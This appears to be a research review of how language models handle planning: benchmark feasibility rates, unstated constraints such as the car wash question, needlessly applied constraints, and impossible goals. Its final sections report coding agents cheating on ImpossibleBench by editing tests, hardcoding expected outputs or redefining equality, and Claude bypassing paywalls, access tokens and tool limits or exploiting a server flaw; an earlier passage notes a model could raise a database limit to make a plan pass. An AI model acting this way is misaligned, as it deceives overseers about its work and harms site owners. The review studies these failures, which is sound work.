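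GPT-5.2-pro had the highest feasibility rate, but 35% of its answers were infeasible. Its feasible answers reached 95% of the best possible value on average. Staying within the limits was harder than finding an efficient plan. The table shows the percentage of feasible answers in seven of the ten areas.

| Problem | What the model decides | Average of six models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production mix | how many units of each product to make | 83.3 | 95 |
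| Order fulfilment | which stock supplies which order | 79.2 | 90 |
| Job shop | when each machine does each operation | 76.7 | 95 |
| Vehicle routing | which vehicle drives which route | 41.7 | 80 |
| Bin packing | which item goes in which container | 26.7 | 70 |
| Project planning | when each task starts and finishes | 8.3 | 25 |
| Crew assignment | how many hours each worker spends on each task | 0.8 | 5 |

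A plan fails if it breaks any constraint, so these rates don't show which limit the plans break most often. Some of the differences may also come from misunderstandings of the task. In vehicle routing, OpenAI's three models produced feasible plans for 65–80% of the problems, while the other three models, from Anthropic and Google, all scored exactly 10%. GPT-5.2-pro scored 95% on job-shop scheduling but 5% on project planning, although both involve putting jobs in order over time. Tso and colleagues list misunderstood durations among the systematic errors. A model that always counted a task as finishing one period too late, for example, could fail nearly every project even if it handled the rest of the plan correctly.

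Crew assignment is hard because the plan must cover all the work, use only qualified people and keep their workloads balanced. Each requirement is easy to meet alone, but a change that fixes one tends to violate another.

In *SCHEDBench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) tested 13 models without tools on 1,132 scheduling problems taken from standard research collections and translated into English. On average, only 15.2% of the schedules were feasible. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate at 55.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 29.5%, while GPT-5.4 reached 3.7%. The large gap between successive GPT versions suggests that settings played a part, because the models generally ran on their default settings, which may allow very different amounts of reasoning.

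GPT-5.5 produced feasible schedules for 98% of the 262 job-shop problems but only 22% of the 400 standard project problems, and 4% of the hardest 200. A job-shop machine does one operation at a time, so the planner only has to avoid overlaps. Project activities can share a team or a stock of equipment, so the planner has to add up what they need at every moment. That could explain much of the difference, although the problems differ in other ways too. GPT-5.5 did better on 300 project problems that offer several ways to carry out an activity, producing feasible schedules for 57% of them, even though they contain more than twice as many constraints on average.

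If there is no deadline, a planner can usually avoid overbooking a team by scheduling one activity at a time. The SCHEDBench project problems require the shortest schedule, so some models probably broke a limit while trying to save time. *R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) removes this incentive by asking for any schedule that satisfies all the constraints, whatever its length.

Sharma and Sharma also reworded 470 of their problems without changing the underlying constraints. The models then produced fewer feasible schedules, and reordering the constraints in the prompt had the clearest effect. A solver would treat all versions of a problem as identical, so part of the models' difficulty lies in reading the constraints rather than in finding a schedule.

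### Where totals go wrong

At least four kinds of error can push a plan over a limit. The simplest is an arithmetic error, but available error counts don't show how common it is. Zhao and colleagues put 61–84% of each model's failures under "wrong calculation / assignment", a category that includes both arithmetic errors and poor scheduling and allocation decisions. Even with correct addition, a total can be wrong because the plan uses the wrong figures. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an agent looks up a price of 100 yuan and then writes 150 in the itinerary.

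A second error is losing track of the running total. In one pouring problem with 100 one-litre vessels, a model emptied vessel 8 and then poured another litre from it four steps later. Each calculation was simple, but the model used the wrong starting amount. Zhao and colleagues attribute 11.3% of GPT-5.4's failures to losing track of the state in some way.

Double-booking means assigning the same resource, such as a machine, a worker or an hour of the day, to two parts of a plan at the same time. A similar error is booking more of something than exists, as when Claude Opus 4.5 tried to put four travellers on a flight with two seats left.

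A model may also ignore a limit altogether. Omitted requirements account for 15.1% of GPT-5.4's failures on PlanningBench and 19.9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, though some of these are missing details rather than broken limits.

A calculator prevents arithmetic slips, and a written record of the state helps the model keep running totals. A solver does both and also prevents double-booking. None of these tools helps with an ignored limit if the model also leaves that limit out of the problem it gives the solver.

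### Handing the problem to a solver

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches on the same tasks. The model either wrote the plan directly or translated the task into PDDL for a conventional planner, in which case it could use error reports to revise the translation. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs of 50 problems.

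| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Logistics, disguised names | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Meeting planning | 85.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Trip planning | 5.3 | 3.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

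The planner removed 87% of GPT-5.4's failures on depots and all of its failures on both kinds of logistics task. These tasks involve deciding which truck or plane moves which package and in what order, and they have no weights or budgets. The planner made little difference on the calendar, meeting and trip tasks, where times or days have to fit together. Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing on any task, mostly because it had few failures to remove.

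The trip planning results may be inaccurate. Gemini 3 Flash solved 98% of the trips and GPT-5.4 solved 5%, which is odd because the two models perform similarly on meetings. An LLM judge compared each answer with a reference plan, and La Malfa and colleagues warn that such judges are unreliable. The smaller GPT-5-mini did benefit from the planner, which raised its average on these three kinds of task from 38.0% to 51.5%.

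ConstraintBench suggests how much a solver could achieve on problems with real quantities. Tso and colleagues kept only problems that Gurobi could solve, so a model would have given no infeasible answers if it had translated every problem correctly and passed it to Gurobi.

If a language model leaves out a limit when it translates a problem for a solver, the omission won't show in the solver's output. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a formal description of a scheduling problem and a compiler prepares it for a solver. As a safeguard, a separate program then checks the finished schedule against the original data. This works in a benchmark, where the original data already exist in a formal version, but someone who starts with only a written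 request has nothing equivalent to check against.

Another option is to take the limits from a source that the language model didn't write. Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff (2026), in *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning*, built a factory planning system around an existing database of what each machine can do. Software converts the database into constraints for a solver that handles both logic and arithmetic. The language model interprets the user's request and explains the result, but the solver chooses the steps and quantities. The system correctly handled all four solvable planning requests in its test. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

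When the solver finds no plan, the language model can suggest changes to the database, and a person has to approve them before the solver tries again. Without that approval, the model could make a plan pass by raising a machine's limit in the database without any change to the machine itself.

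## Constraints that the task does not state

A PDDL file for washing a car would list the car being at the car wash as a precondition. People asking for advice leave this out because it seems obvious. In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The post then drew more than 900 comments on Hacker News, a technology forum (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*).

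For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the car wash question and had it choose between walking and driving and give a reason. On a single try, 11 models chose driving, the correct answer. When each model got ten more tries, only five chose driving every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 chose it sometimes, and 33 never did, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of 10,000 people asked the same question, 71.5% chose driving.

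Some of the correct answers were accidental. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on its single try, and its stated reason was that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In all ten later tries, it gave the same reason but chose walking.

### Removing the constraint

A model could also get the question right by treating driving as the safe answer to any walk-or-drive question. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by pairing each question with a version where the hidden constraint doesn't apply. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash doesn't need the car there, so walking is the better answer.

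Let $p_A$ be the probability that a model chooses the action the constraint requires (here, driving) when the constraint applies. Let $p_R$ be the probability that it chooses the same action when the constraint has gone. The model's selectivity is

$$S = p_A - p_R.$$

A perfectly selective model scores 1. A model that always says "drive" scores 0, and so does one that always says "walk".

Ordinary benchmarks report only $p_A$. A fairer score averages the accuracy on both versions, which comes to $(1+S)/2$. Ordinary accuracy differs from it by

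$$p_A - \frac{1+S}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\big[\,p_R - (1-p_A)\,\big].$$

In the brackets, $p_R$ is how often the model applies a constraint that is absent, and $1-p_A$ is how often it misses a real one. Ordinary accuracy therefore overstates the performance of any model that applies absent constraints more often than it misses real ones.

For example, suppose a model answers each version of the car wash question seven times, saying "drive" all seven times when the car needs washing and three times when the errand is a gift card. Then $p_A = 1$, $p_R = 3/7$ and its selectivity is $S = 4/7 \approx 0.57$. Its ordinary accuracy is 100%, but its average over both versions is only 79%. Another model says "drive" five times for the wash and once for the gift card. Its selectivity is also 4/7, but its ordinary accuracy is 71%. The two models respond equally strongly to the constraint, but the first scores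 much higher on an ordinary benchmark because it says "drive" more often in both versions.

### How distance competes with the constraint

Li and colleagues began with seven open models, whose exact answer probabilities they could calculate. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for a car wash and for a coffee shop, and computed

$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive}).$$

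In all seven models, the car wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee shop curve, only lower. The need for the car affected the answer roughly as a longer walk would. If it had decided the answer, $s$ would have been negative for the car wash at every distance. At 10 metres, however, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash, so it still favoured walking to the car wash by about 134 to 1. It switched to driving at 5 km for the coffee shop and at 2 km for the car wash.

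GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to prefer driving in all six wordings of the car wash question. But it favoured walking by just 2.5 to 1 or so even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest shift toward driving was enough to change its answer. In a wider test, it respected constraints like the one in the car wash question 31.7% of the time.

The method did not let the models reason before answering, so these curves show only their immediate inclinations.

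### Which constraints models miss

The wider test, the Heuristic Override Benchmark, has 500 prompts. In 142 of them, a tempting feature such as a short distance, a low price or a quick method conflicts with an unstated constraint. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and an LLM judge graded the answers. Average accuracy on the 142 prompts was 84.2%. On 19 scenarios written with a strong, medium or weak temptation, accuracy was 70.0%, 76.1% and 84.3% respectively.

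Li and colleagues also wrote versions with the constraint removed, but most of these changed much more than the constraint. They audited 100 pairs, and only four met their later standard for a minimal edit. They therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios in which a very small edit removes the constraint. In one, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. Five people judged every version, and at least four had to agree on the better action. Ten models then chose between two labelled options, seven times for each version, and a simple program extracted their choices.

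The table gives average percentages by type of constraint. The 500-prompt test covers 14 models and CORE-100 covers ten.

| Constraint | Example | 500-prompt test: respected | CORE-100: respected when present | CORE-100: applied when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | the car must be at the car wash | 61.5 | 72.9 | 18.8 |
| Capability | nobody can carry a sofa on foot | 91.0 | 92.3 | 20.6 |
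| Validity | a car with a flat tyre can't be driven | 93.3 | 99.5 | 21.5 |
| Scope | a petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9 | 99.6 | 21.4 |
| Procedure | the shop is closed | 81.7 | 99.7 | 28.0 |

Models most often miss constraints on where an object must be (presence constraints). In CORE-100, GPT-5.4 respected these in only 47% of its answers but always respected the other types. When the errand was getting new tyres fitted across the street, the ten models chose driving only 46% of the time on average, even though the car had to be there.

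Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, found a similar weakness with 100 short puzzles in 20 categories. Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 40.0% on questions about implicit physical constraints, such as whether to walk or sail to a dock that will repair your boat. Scores on these questions ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 73% for Claude Opus 4.6. Only one other category, judging what an observer can see from a given position, was as hard. Each category has only five questions, and Tang did not test people on the questions.

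### Constraints applied where they don't hold

The last column of the table shows that models also mistakenly applied constraints that were absent. They did so about a fifth of the time, and for every type of constraint. The next table gives the CORE-100 results by model, as probabilities.

| Model | Respects a real constraint ($p_A$) | Applies an absent one ($p_R$) | Selectivity ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|
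| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

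Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but it applied an absent one in 18% of trials. It ranks first by ordinary accuracy and fourth by selectivity. All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, so ordinary accuracy overstates their performance by 4 to 11 percentage points.

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, and its lead of 0.009 is well within the margin of error. The human figure is probably too high, because the same raters' judgments decided which scenarios entered the test, and because they could answer "both" or "it depends" while the models had to choose. A new group of people facing the same forced choice might well score below several of these models.

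Selectivity weights both mistakes equally, but in a plan they are rarely equally harmful. A person could arrive at the car wash without the car after missing a constraint, but applying an absent one might only mean driving 50 metres for a gift card. DeepSeek R1 missed 3.6% of real constraints and applied 12.1% of absent ones, compared with 0% and 18.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. If tasks with and without the constraint were equally common, Opus would be the better choice whenever a missed constraint did more than about 1.75 times as much harm as a needless precaution, as it usually would for a household robot working near a hot stove.

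Needless precautions add up in a longer plan. A planner that hires a van to move every lamp, for example, uses up money and vehicles that later steps may need.

### Why promising prompts didn't help

Jo tried several ways of getting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer the car wash question correctly, with 20 tries each. The model scored 0% on the bare question, and still scored 0% when told that it was an expert adviser. It scored 85% when it also had to write down the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, while its description centred on the person in the three failures.

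This simple fix may not work in a real product. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same four-part format scored 100% on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 when used alone, but between 0% and 30% as part of a longer prompt from a working application. Neither experiment included an errand for which walking was right, so they can't show whether the format helped the model notice the unstated constraint or just made it more likely to answer "drive".

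Li and colleagues tested an instruction that tells the model to list the conditions that must be true for the goal to succeed. On the 500-prompt test, GPT-5.4 answered 65.8% of the prompts correctly in all ten tries without the instruction and 74.8% with it. Llama 4 Scout's share rose by 6.6 percentage points, to 57.8%. Llama's improvement came from prompts with the constraint removed. On prompts where a constraint applied, which the instruction was meant to help with, Llama's score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

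On CORE-100, the same prompt barely changed how often GPT-5.4 missed constraints, but made it apply absent constraints five percentage points more often. In the earlier test, GPT-5.4 had improved on both kinds of prompt. It is unclear why the results disagree, because the two tests differ in their pairs, answer format and grading. CORE-100's result is more reliable because its pairs are closely matched and no language model grades the answers.

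The group tried three such prompts on four models, asking them to think step by step, to list conditions, or to break the goal into steps or resources. Of the 12 combinations, only breaking down the goal with DeepSeek R1 clearly raised selectivity, by 0.041. A fourth prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable, cut R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. R1 then often answered as if the constraint applied when it didn't.

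### Why a judge misgraded correct answers

Grading can also make a model look over-cautious. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers whose correctness they already knew. It graded all 480 correctly when the grading instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the answer being graded.

In another round, the grading instructions also described the scenario's original constraint, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle. Grading stayed perfect where that constraint applied. Where the edit had removed it, GPT-5.4 still applied it and marked 95 of the 96 correct answers as wrong. An LLM judge that checks plans could make the same mistake if it uses a standard list of constraints that don't all apply to every plan.

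### Three explanations

Models that fail the car wash question probably do know that washing a car requires the car. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases, although Jo's question strongly hints at the answer. In one of Wunderlich's runs, the same model mentioned that its user might need to drive the car into the wash and then recommended walking.

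Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested this on a larger scale with 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The requests include numbers that could prompt a calculation. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, noticed the problem but went along with the request in 44.0% of cases, and rejected the request in only 27.1%. Wu and colleagues then took cases where four models had noticed the problem but gone along, and asked about the underlying fact without the original task. The models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. Because they had already mentioned the problem in all of these cases, the result doesn't show what they knew when they never mentioned it.

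A more plausible explanation is that the models have the knowledge but don't use it when choosing an answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, looked for this knowledge in two open models. They trained a simple classifier on each model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) to tell whether the constraint applied. The classifier was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B.

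The researchers also took a model's activations on a prompt that stated the constraint and copied them into the same model's run on a prompt that didn't. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the average odds of the correct answer from about 4:1 to roughly 2,400:1, with little effect on prompts where the constraint was absent. In GPT-OSS-20B, it changed almost nothing. By this measure, the information was therefore available in both models, but the researchers could get only one of them to use it.

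The classifier may have detected differences in length and wording instead of the constraint. The experiment appears to use scenarios from before CORE-100's careful validation, and the group's earlier pairs often differed in those ways. The copying experiment is stronger evidence, but its success comes from only one model.

Li, Krishnan and Padman also report that prompts like those above cut accuracy by an average of more than 40 percentage points when the constraint was absent. In the CORE-100 experiment, the three main prompts raised the rate of applying absent constraints by at most five points. The CORE-100 figures are more trustworthy because the larger figures come from an LLM judge.

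The third explanation is that the question is odd and walking is a reasonable answer to it. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* notes that some people blamed the testers for leaving out information. People don't normally ask how to get a car to a car wash, and more than a quarter of the people in Wunderlich's comparison chose walking. CORE-100's list of rejected scenarios also appears to include the car wash pair, which suggests that one version was not clear enough for the human raters.

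Ambiguity about where the car is does not seem to explain the error. Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home with a Honda Civic in the driveway, and the model still recommended walking in most of its 20 tries. Models also missed 27% of the presence constraints in CORE-100, where the raters had agreed on the answer. The reasons that models gave Wunderlich were about fuel and convenience, not the possibility that the car was already at the car wash.

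Odd wording may explain more of the opposite mistake, over-caution. Raters found the versions without the constraint less natural, and a person who asks whether to drive to a car wash for a gift card might well want the car washed too, so some of the over-caution could be a sensible guess about what the person wants. Unused knowledge is the best explanation for the missed presence constraints.

### Newer models

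The car wash question itself is no longer very informative. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, said that models have now learned it from the internet. In a later run published by Opper, the company behind the 53-model test, one answer cited the earlier results as evidence for driving.

Models still make mistakes on new questions. In July 2026, Wu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 54.8% of their unworkable requests, up from 44.5% for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 rejected 45.5%, up from 41.2% for GPT-5.4. The researchers kept requests that had fooled a strong model and rewrote those that hadn't, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Models released since then would probably do better.

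More reasoning may help, but the evidence is limited. Chris Hay, also at IBM, said that the models failing the car wash question were mostly small or had their reasoning switched off. In BrainBench, extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on physical constraints by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7. Tang's totals imply 15 answers per model in that category, so GPT-5.4 gained two correct answers and Claude Opus 4.6 lost one.

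DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model in CORE-100, rejected only 14.4% of the requests in Wu and colleagues' test and came tenth out of 12. The two tests may have used different settings, but they also set different tasks. In CORE-100, a model only has to pick which of two options works. In Wu and colleagues' test, it has to object to a request that nobody has questioned. Someone asking for a plan usually needs the model to do the same, because they won't have listed the workable alternative.

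## Goals that no feasible plan can reach

Some ordinary-looking requests are impossible, such as delivering the van's three loads within 8 hours with an 11 kW charger. The useful answer is to explain that the goal can't be met because even the shortest route takes too long.

A planner can fail by producing a plan for an impossible goal or by rejecting a feasible one. As with the selectivity score for unstated constraints, a test has to count both mistakes, because a system that called every goal impossible would never miss an impossible one.

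### Why impossibility is hard to prove

Proving that a goal is unreachable requires ruling out every possible plan, whereas a single valid plan proves that it is reachable. Sometimes a short argument is enough to rule them all out. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which a robot with two grippers must carry balls between rooms. At the start, neither gripper is free and neither holds a ball. The robot needs a free gripper to pick up a ball, but it can free a gripper only by dropping a ball it has already picked up. It can therefore never pick up or drop a ball.

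Finding such an argument requires working out what can never become true, which models rarely managed on the ACPBench Hard questions. Where no short argument exists, a program has to check every alternative. The van's three loads can be split in only a few ways, but the number grows very quickly with more customers.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a more fundamental limit. The paper defines planning as either finding moves that lead to the goal or proving that none do. For any deterministic AI system that never makes a false claim and that people trust never to make one, there is a planning problem to which it answers "don't know" even though a short proof shows that the goal is unreachable.

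The proof builds on the problem of deciding whether a computer program will ever halt. Roughly, it uses a planning problem whose goal becomes reachable only if the system declares it unreachable. An accurate system can't declare this, because doing so would make the declaration false. The goal therefore remains unreachable, and a person who trusts the system can see why. Delivery schedules don't involve problems this contrived, and the practical obstacle there is the number of alternatives.

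A solver's proof of impossibility also holds only in the model it was given. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) describes a robot task that a solver reported as unsolvable because the model had no action for starting the microwave. A language model proposed the missing action, and the solver tried again. This fix is valid only if the robot can actually start a microwave. If the language model can't propose a fix, the system accepts that the task can't be done.

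### Ten impossible tasks out of fifty

The gripper task comes from an October 2026 study led from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The study has 50 tasks, ten in each of five domains. Three domains are standard (Blocksworld, the gripper robot, and parcels that travel by truck and plane), and the group wrote two new ones, about assigning internet traffic to servers and hospital patients to beds. The language model is given the rules, the starting situation and the goal in English. Each action is then checked against a PDDL version, which the model never sees, to determine whether it is possible.

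Two tasks in each domain are impossible, usually because the researchers made a small change to a solvable one. For instance, they removed the only truck in the destination city, or cut a server's capacity below its required load. One Blocksworld task asks for a tower that loops back on itself.

In half of the experiment, the models wrote the whole plan in advance. In the other half, they acted step by step in a simulator, using each turn to inspect the situation or change it. Attempting an action whose preconditions weren't met ended the episode. In both halves, the models could declare the task unsolvable, and the instructions explained how. The researchers tested four models with six ways of prompting for a plan and three agent designs, for a total of 1,800 episodes, 360 of them on impossible tasks.

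| Model | Best success in advance (%) | Best success when acting (%) | Impossible tasks recognised (of 90 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 40.0 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0 | 32.5 | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 12.5 | 1 |

The models correctly declared a task unsolvable in 32 of 360 episodes with impossible tasks, or 8.9%. They wrongly declared a task unsolvable in one of 1,440 episodes with solvable tasks. The models therefore rarely declared a task unsolvable, but they were right in 32 of the 33 cases where they did.

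Even the 8.9% depends heavily on one task. Of the 22 correct refusals by models planning in advance, 13 were on the gripper task with the two-line proof, which they recognised as impossible in about half of its 24 episodes. On the other nine tasks, they correctly refused in 9 of 216 episodes, or about 4%.

The drop in success from 77.5% to 40% is odd, because acting step by step should never be harder here. An agent had enough turns to read the whole task with four inspections, write a full plan and then carry it out. The rule that a single precondition violation fails an agent doesn't explain the gap, because it also applies to plans written in advance.

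Only 7.3% of the agents' actions followed a check of the current state, and in 58% of the episodes in which they acted, the agents never checked it. A model that plans in advance can't check the state either, so the lack of checking doesn't explain the drop. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan.

On the impossible tasks, about nine in ten of the agents' failures ended in a precondition violation. In one design, the model that chose each action also reviewed it before it was carried out. The review used only the information the agent already had, and this design identified none of the impossible tasks as impossible.

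These results do not describe current systems. All four models are several generations old, and the group chose models without extended reasoning because the prompting methods being tested were invented for such models. The results also cover only ten impossible tasks, with one run per task for each set-up.

### Do reasoning models still miss impossible tasks?

The early reasoning model o1-preview recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems, according to earlier work that the Barcelona group cites. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on plans for using software tools. They made 400 impossible versions of 100 solvable tasks by adding contradictory demands, leaving out information, removing a necessary tool or withholding an image. The table shows the percentage of these impossible tasks that five of the 12 models refused, alongside their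 success on ordinary whole-plan tasks. An LLM judge graded the responses.

| Model | Ordinary tasks: correct plans | Contradictory demands | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 80 | 40 | 75 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 65 | 43 | 65 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 72 | 19 | 16 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0 | 77 | 65 | 75 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 78 | 39 | 30 | 64 |

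GPT-5 did best, averaging 71% over the four types, so it still attempted more than a quarter of the impossible tasks. Being good at planning didn't reliably help. GPT-4o wrote a correct plan for only a fifth of the ordinary tasks, yet it averaged 53% on the impossible ones, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (47%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (40%).

GPT-4o also did far better here than in the Barcelona study, where it recognised 16%. The kind of impossibility probably explains much of the difference. A careful reader can spot contradictory demands because both are stated in the prompt. To see that a missing truck makes a delivery impossible, the reader has to trace the parcel's route to the destination airport and check how it would travel from there. The closest equivalent in the table is the missing tool, and GPT-4o refused only 30% of those tasks.

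Sun and colleagues also ran 300 cases in which a tool broke down but a substitute was available, so giving up was the wrong response. The models gave up in 0–2% of them. They had to choose only the next action, not write a whole plan, but the result is consistent with the single false refusal in Barcelona. When the models make errors, it is almost always by attempting a goal they should have given up on.

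In robotics, models are even more prone to go along with instructions they shouldn't follow. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, paired 1,250 photographs from robot datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Some are impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup, or judging whether an orange smells bad with only a camera and a gripper. Others, such as "Move that over there", require the robot to ask a question first. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0% of the instructions. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model made for planning robot actions, held back on 16.5%.

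Better prompting raised the robotics model's figure to 93.6%. The model may already have been able to detect most of the problems and only needed a prompt that allowed objections, or the prompt may have made it object to nearly everything. Holding back is the correct response to all 6,069 instructions, so a robot that refused every request would score 100%. The higher figure is therefore an improvement only if the robot still carries out ordinary requests. Some of the instructions may also be feasible, because a program derived them from a language model's descriptions of the photographs, and Yeke and colleagues acknowledge that errors in those descriptions carry over into the instructions.

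The scheduling tests described earlier reveal little about whether models can recognise that a problem has no solution. ConstraintBench contains only problems that have one. Zhao and colleagues treat recognising infeasibility as one of the hardest requirements their generator can build into a task, but the overall scores combine it with the other requirements. The most recent models with a relevant result are in Wu and colleagues' test of unworkable requests, where Claude Opus 4.7 rejected just over half. Those requests depend more on everyday knowledge than on long chains of actions, so the result is only a rough guide to planning.

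### What blocked agents do

An electric van can't run on an empty battery, but many limits on software agents don't make an action physically impossible. Examples include a rule against editing a file and a fee for access to some data. An agent that can't reach its goal within the rules may therefore still be able to reach it by breaking them.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often programming agents cheat when they can't pass the tests honestly. They took ordinary tasks, each with a written specification and tests that check the finished code, and altered the tests to contradict the specification. In one task, the specification implies that a function should return 2, but the altered test requires 3. The agents were told to prioritize the specification and not to change the tests, so any agent that passed must have cheated.

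GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from real software projects in which one test's expected result had been altered, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short self-contained problems with one altered result, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests despite being told not to. Others wrote code that recognised the exact test and returned the expected result, or redefined equality so that every comparison came out true.

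A low cheating rate doesn't show that agents recognise impossible tasks. An agent that writes correct code, fails the altered test and keeps trying until its attempts run out has behaved honestly, but it hasn't told anyone that the task was impossible.

The instructions made a large difference. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strict prompt. On the real projects, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the contradictory tasks under the strict prompt and 66% under a looser one.

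Letting the agent end the task by flagging it for a human worked better there. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. It also slightly lowered performance on ordinary, solvable tasks, presumably in part because agents sometimes flagged a task they could have finished. Zhong and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile.

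These 2025 models were tested on artificial tasks, but newer models have behaved similarly on live websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes cases involving Claude. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, it reached data that a website had placed behind an access token or a fee, and it used link shorteners to get past the limits of its own page-fetching tool. In other cases, it submitted a sensitive form or exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server.

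Anthropic judges that the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has nonetheless cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. Anthropic selected these cases because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often Claude stops when it should. Some of the goals may also have been achievable, since someone with the authority to pay the fee or issue a token might have agreed if Claude had asked.

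### Whether training and scoring favour the attempt

Suppose a test gives one point for a valid plan or a correct refusal and nothing for anything else. A model assigns probability $u$ to the goal being impossible and probability $p$ to its best plan being valid. Refusing has the higher expected score only if $u > p$. On a test such as ConstraintBench, which has no impossible tasks, $u$ is zero, so even a plan with a 1% chance of working has a higher expected score than refusing.

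A test can change this by deducting $c$ points for a plan that fails and giving zero for "I don't know". A model that can't prove the goal impossible should then submit a plan only if

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If the deduction is three points, the plan needs a better than 75% chance of being valid. A penalty of that size is closer to how seriously a dispatcher would take a van stranded 70 km from home.

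Scoring can't explain the Barcelona results, though. A correct refusal there counted as much as a perfect plan, and 10 of the 50 tasks were impossible, so a model that refused everything would have got 10 right. In 16 of the 18 set-ups with the two smaller models, the model got fewer than 10 and would have scored better by refusing every task. Yet these models almost never refused, so their tendency to attempt tasks must have existed before the test.

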